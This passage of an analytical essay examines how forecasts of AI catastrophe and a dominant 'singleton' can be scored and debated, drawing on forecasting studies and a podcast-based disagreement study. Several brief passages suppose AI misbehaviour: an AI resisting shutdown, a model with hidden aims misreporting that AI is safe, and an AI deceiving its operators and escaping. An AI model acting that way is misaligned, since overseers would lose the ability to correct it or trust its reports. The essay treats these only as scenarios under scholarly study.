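Researchers can't wait for the outcome, so they have looked for other ways to score forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe "intersubjective" measures, which identify skilled forecasters by comparing their answers with other people's before the outcomes are known. In one of these, reciprocal scoring, organisers put skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate with each other, and score each person on how closely they predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to reason carefully, the best strategy is to work out the most defensible answer and report it.

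Reciprocal scoring solves the extinction problem, because the organisers can pay people next week for a forecast about 2100. It also rewards effort on questions with no deadline. But it measures only how well people predict other careful forecasters' answers. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and every group shares a bias that leads it to say 1%, a forecaster gets a perfect score for saying 1% and a bad one for saying 10%. A panellist who has seen earlier surveys can also score well by repeating the usual number. Reciprocal scoring is therefore least useful when the experts might all be wrong for the same reason, which many people worry about with AGI.

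### Looking for early signs

To build a conditional tree, forecasters start from the distant question and look for earlier events that would change their answer to it. They estimate the chance of each event, then the chance of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. The most useful events are uncertain and would change the final forecast a lot. In the example below, the event is that by 2030 a leading AI resists shutdown in ordinary use and its developer can't train the behaviour away.

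| | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 4% | 35% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.25% | 10% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 1% | 25% |

In 2030, people could grade the first row. If the event had happened, the sceptic would score 0.64 and the worried forecaster 0.16. By their own reasoning, the sceptic would also have to raise their forecast of catastrophe from 1% to 4%. But the other rows would remain ungraded, and the two forecasters' estimates would still differ by a factor of almost nine.

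In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to look for the sources of such disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the disputed outcome as an existential catastrophe by 2100, which could mean extinction, a severe fall in population or very low well-being. Asking opponents to name the evidence that would change their minds is useful even without a score, because it stops them from explaining away that evidence later.

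Researchers can also grade the two sides' theories on questions that have nothing to do with catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked about AI research, data centres and technology companies' hiring, partly to test the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. The best-known example came earlier, in 2021 and 2022, when Christiano put the odds of AI being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky put them above 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold.

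If their forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, Christiano scores 0.85 and Yudkowsky scores 0.71. Both did badly, but Yudkowsky did better. Because he had thought the result twice as likely, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by two to one. Several more independent results like this would add up to strong evidence, but it is less clear what they would show. The Olympiad result came sooner than Christiano expected, but a DeepMind system had reached the silver standard a year earlier, which fits Christiano's view that a slightly worse version usually comes first. A question about a mathematics competition also can't test whether the winner of a race to AGI would dominate everyone else.

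AI forecasters offer another way around the shortage of evidence. Models can answer thousands of questions, and one matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. Accuracy on those questions doesn't show that they are accurate about 2050. The four models in the institute's project gave chances of an AI catastrophe by then that ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. On this subject, a model with hidden aims would also have a reason to report that AI is safe.

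### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can rest on past cases, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents does, or on a well-tested theory, as estimates of asteroid impacts partly do. AI has never caused an extinction and no accepted theory predicts one, so these estimates rest only on personal judgement. They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on someone's intuition doesn't qualify.

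One reply is that governments make this judgement even if they refuse to state it. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk were negligible, and it should justify that too. Rough estimates can also be good enough to act on. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a $10 billion safeguard would halve the risk of it. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.02%. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at about 2% and its AI experts at 12%, so the safeguard would be worth buying even if both groups had overestimated the risk by a factor of fifty.

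The reply is much weaker for expensive policies. If halving the risk required a long pause in AI development that cost $2.5 trillion, the pause would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%. The superforecasters' estimate is below that threshold and the experts' is above it, and no existing score shows which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whatever the risk. That works for cheap safeguards, but a government deciding whether to pause has to rely on one estimate or the other, at least implicitly.

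## What philosophical analysis can and cannot settle

If nobody can check forecasts about a singleton in time for the results to be useful, people have to judge the arguments behind the forecasts. Some scholars think this is a job for philosophers and historians as much as for computer scientists. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about how history and technology work, and that technical knowledge can't settle those disagreements.

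### Views of history behind forecasts of AI

Fisher and Severini divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and transform society, and sceptics, who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak sceptics also make long-term predictions about technology but use a different model. Strong sceptics doubt that such predictions are worth making, as the economist Daron Acemoglu did when he refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

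The camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence is possible outside biology and whether people could recognise it, how much of history a forecast should cover, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini say that every forecaster needs answers to all three, but that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof".

They illustrate this with a long argument between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but thinks successive technologies add up to endless exponential growth. Modis thinks the total will level off too. It is hard to distinguish these views using data from the early part of a curve, because growth on a standard S-curve is only 1% slower than exponential at 1% of the ceiling and 10% slower at 10%.

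People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90% in the United States.

Surveys may not avoid the problem. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took its dates from polls of experts instead of from Kurzweil's curve, but Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts had absorbed Kurzweil's assumptions. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and people who took AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply.

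These are good reasons to examine the assumptions behind a forecast, but "not liable to scientific proof" covers different cases. Nobody can prove that innovation will keep accelerating, but evidence can make it more or less likely. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. How much history to use is partly a question of method, but people can check which methods have produced better forecasts. Only the first question, about genuine intelligence, might remain open no matter what anyone observed.

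Fisher and Severini ask whether AGI will transform society. AGI could transform every economy and leave as many independent states as there are now, so their conclusion doesn't automatically extend to singletons. Part of it does, because the case for one dominant system depends on whether progress accelerates, and Bostrom's extrapolation from tribes to a world government depends on how far back he looks. Whether a machine is genuinely intelligent hardly matters here, because one that could outdo every rival at research and war would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing. Philosophers of history have little to say about how quickly a rival could copy a model or whether a navy could find every enemy submarine.

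Philosophical criticism might also slow the race to build AGI. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in inevitable AGI can be self-fulfilling, because it gives companies and states a reason to race. A government that thinks the winner will rule the world has an even stronger reason, but it could lose that reason if the argument for dominance is shown to be weak.

### Taking a prediction apart

Armstrong and colleagues offer practical tools for judging such arguments. They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types.

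| Type | An example they give | An example from this debate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | A singleton will eventually form |
| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to copy, many people will lose their jobs | If AI takes over AI research, the leading project will dominate |
| Plan | Scanning and simulating a brain will produce AI | A treaty with chip inspections will stop a secret project |
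| Issue or general claim | AI requires a new understanding of knowledge | Nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence |

Armstrong and colleagues' first tool is to find the part of an argument that observations could refute. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine could equal a human mind. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains a true sentence that the system can't prove, and Lucas thought that people could see that such sentences are true. His conclusion is hard to test because it puts no limit on what a machine can do. Armstrong and colleagues derive from it the weaker prediction that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference.

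The claim that AGI will produce a singleton needs similar treatment, because it has no deadline. A testable part might be that once AI does at least 95% of the research at the leading company, the company's lead over its nearest rival will grow during the following year. A shrinking lead would count against the idea that rivals can't keep up. As with Lucas, the testable claim is weaker than the original, because the company's lead could grow while it was still far from dominating anyone.

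The second tool is to state an argument's hidden assumptions. Lucas assumed that a real computer program is more like a formal system that has already proved everything it can than like a fallible person. People who predict a singleton often assume that the leading project will act as a unit, but a company's managers, staff and government may want different things, and the government could take over the company before it pulled ahead. They also tend to assume that rivals will wait while the leader turns its research into power, although rivals could form an alliance or attack the leader's data centres.

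Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual resiliency check" for forecasts that extend a historical pattern, which tests whether the pattern would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. Robin Hanson predicted another economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. But industry might have started with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked coal, so the timing looks too accidental to support a forecast. Moore's law does better on this check, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from improving.

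Imagining alternative histories supports the general direction of Bostrom's trend towards larger political units but weakens the inference that the trend ends in a single government. In almost any plausible history, farmers and city-dwellers would have formed larger groups than hunter-gatherers did. But the trend's apparent strength depends on how particular events turned out. If the European empires had survived the world wars, the world would have far fewer governments today and the trend would look much stronger. This method is limited because nobody can rerun history to find out whether the imagined alternatives were really possible.

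### Which premises are philosophical

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort premises more finely. Definitional premises give the meaning of a term, factual premises describe the present or the past, forecasts predict what will happen, causal premises state what leads to what, and evaluative premises judge something good or bad. The table applies these categories to the five premises of the argument for a singleton and to the further claim that the result would be a dystopia.

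| Premise, in brief | Main type | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Forecast | Records of how much research people still do |
| Progress accelerates | Causal | A second doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power |
| Rivals can't copy fast enough | Causal | The gaps between projects over several years |
| A lead brings power over rivals | Causal and definitional | Evidence about weapons, and an agreed meaning of "decisive strategic advantage" |
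| The leader uses that power | Forecast | How governments behave, and tests of what AI systems aim for |
| The result is a dystopia | Evaluative and forecast | Argument about what makes a world bad, and evidence about the system's goals |

None of the first five premises is a value judgment. The leader's values matter to the fifth, but what a government or an AI values is a factual question, and people can agree on the answer while disagreeing about whether those values are good.

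### What opponents disagree about

Koçak and colleagues also measured which kinds of premise divide people in practice. They used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third compared their work and produced the final version.

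The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except for pairs from the same person. They judged the conclusions incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82%. They then searched for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

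| Type of premise | Average share of the premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. The guests stated many facts but rarely disagreed about them, and they mostly agreed that extinction would be bad. The method can detect disputes about values, since evaluative premises made up 29.6% of the root disagreements when the subject was AI companions.

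The exact percentages deserve less trust than the general pattern. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check didn't cover how disagreements were sorted into types. The 7,526 pairs are far from independent, because each argument appears in dozens of them. After Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, causal premises were still overrepresented by somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions they extracted.

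The sample also contains little about singletons in particular. The models grouped the arguments by the mechanism they relied on. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, but only two argued that rivalry between AIs would protect people, and one argued that competition would keep any single developer from getting far ahead.

Philosophers may be able to help with more than the roughly 15% of roots that concern definitions and values, so the figures don't clearly count against Fisher and Severini. A disagreement about causes may itself come from different ways of reading history, which the five categories don't capture. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed warnings of extinction as untestable, while Yudkowsky described the steps by which an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models labelled their dispute over testability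 "factual", although it is largely about what counts as a scientific claim. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs in the study consists of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who were guests on the podcast three months apart in 2024. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy concluded that permanent control of a superintelligence was effectively impossible. The models found seven disagreements between them and traced these to three roots:

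- **Forecast:** whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **Causal:** whether well-behaved AIs could stop a rogue one before it did irreversible harm.
- **Factual:** whether the historical pattern, in which people find a countermeasure to each new danger, applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that superintelligence won't be "an event" and that breakthroughs spread quickly. He says others reproduced AlphaGo within three months, and that merely knowing something is possible makes it worth a rival's time to try. He compares AI safety to jet engine design, where engineers had no general theory of safe engines but made them extremely reliable through decades of improvements. He expects developers to get some of an AI's guardrails wrong and then correct them, and he calls the idea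 that a slight mistake would kill everyone "ridiculous".

Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that developers would have to write the most complex software ever on the first try and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He accepts that defenders can keep up with AI "for a while", but he thinks they can't do so indefinitely because an attacker needs only one weakness.

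Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on sudden progress. He allows that developers might do a good job with the next few generations of models, and expects control to fail at some later point. LeCun could therefore be right that progress will be gradual without refuting Yampolskiy. If "impossible to control" means only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, LeCun can agree, since he says that no mathematical proof will show a system to be safe. They contradict each other only if Yampolskiy means that control will actually fail.

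The remaining question is whether people could recover from the worst failure, and the analogies to jet engines and perpetual motion assume opposite answers. Engineers could learn from a failed jet engine because the failure didn't kill them all. Well-tested laws of physics make perpetual motion impossible, but no comparable law rules out lasting safety.

LeCun expects recovery mainly because he thinks good AIs will be as capable as bad ones. That assumes no system gets far ahead, so his optimism about control depends partly on his forecast that there will be no singleton. Researchers could test part of this argument by having AI defenders protect a simulated network from increasingly capable attackers. The results would show how large a capability gap the defenders could tolerate, at least below superintelligence.

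### What analysis can establish

The discussion of LeCun and Yampolskiy showed, without new data, that one apparent disagreement was not real and that another mattered more. Analysis can also show that an argument is invalid. For example, "no AI is safe" does not follow from "no program can recognise every safe AI", whatever the facts about AI. Analysis can expose ambiguity, as when two definitions of a decisive strategic advantage lead to different answers about whether America had one in 1945. It can also show that a conclusion depends mainly on one premise, so researchers know what to investigate.

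Suppose someone assigns the five premises of the argument for a singleton probabilities of 90%, 50%, 60%, 40% and 80%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of about 9%. Proving the fourth premise, that a lead brings power over rivals, would raise this to about 22%, while proving the first would raise it only to about 10%. This person would therefore learn more from research on weapons than from research on automation, if each was likely to confirm its premise. But analysis cannot show whether 40% was a reasonable figure for the fourth premise.

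The same is true of the growth model, because people have to estimate a and b from data about research. Logic settles a question about the world only when one of the possible answers contradicts itself. For example, a program that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will do harm would involve a contradiction, so nobody will ever build one. Neither a world with one superintelligence nor a world with ten involves a contradiction, so logic alone can't settle which we will get.

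Values matter more when people decide what to do. Two governments might agree that there is a 5% chance of an uncontrolled singleton and still disagree about whether to pause AI development, because one cares more about future generations and the other about patients whom faster medical research would save. Philosophers can test such views for consistency and work out their consequences, but they can't conclude from a government's priorities that it is mistaken about the facts.

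Some defenders of an argument treat its survival against past objections as evidence for it. Armstrong and colleagues note that critics had often proposed easy solutions to the danger of AI, and that those who warned of it had found a flaw every time. They infer that a new objection that looks obvious is probably wrong too. This is a fair reason to examine objections carefully, but an argument can also survive because nobody can test its premises.

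### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In one case from the early history of AI, a philosopher did better than the experts. This counts against the objection that philosophers' arguments deserve little weight because philosophers have a poor record of predicting technology, for which a sceptic could cite Lucas's argument as an example.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues think their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available. Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, Shannon had founded information theory, and their proposal divided the problem sensibly into parts. The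 four men had solved many hard problems by building simple models, and they assumed the same approach would work for language. Computers could already do mathematics that few people could do, so understanding English, which nearly every English-speaking child can do, didn't look harder.

Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous sentences, and that people rely on context and on unconscious processes that programmers hadn't captured. He also noticed that early success repeatedly led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He turned out to be largely right for several decades.

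But Dreyfus went further and suggested that digital computers were close to their limit. He wrote that nobody could yet do anything "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that in the long run researchers would have to consider non-digital machines. Today's language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguity and context well. The Dartmouth group was badly wrong about the timing but closer than Dreyfus to the truth about what machines could eventually do. Even there it was only partly right, because it expected people to describe each feature of intelligence precisely, whereas modern systems learn most of their abilities from data.

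The two cases show that finding an obstacle is different from proving it is permanent. Researchers in 1965 could have used Dreyfus's list of problems without accepting that digital computers would never solve them. Similarly, Thorstad's bottlenecks might slow an intelligence explosion without preventing one, and Yampolskiy's proofs might identify real difficulties that engineers later work around. Two cases can't establish how well philosophers or computer scientists predict in general, and Dreyfus relied only partly on philosophy, since he had also observed the cycle of excitement and disappointment.
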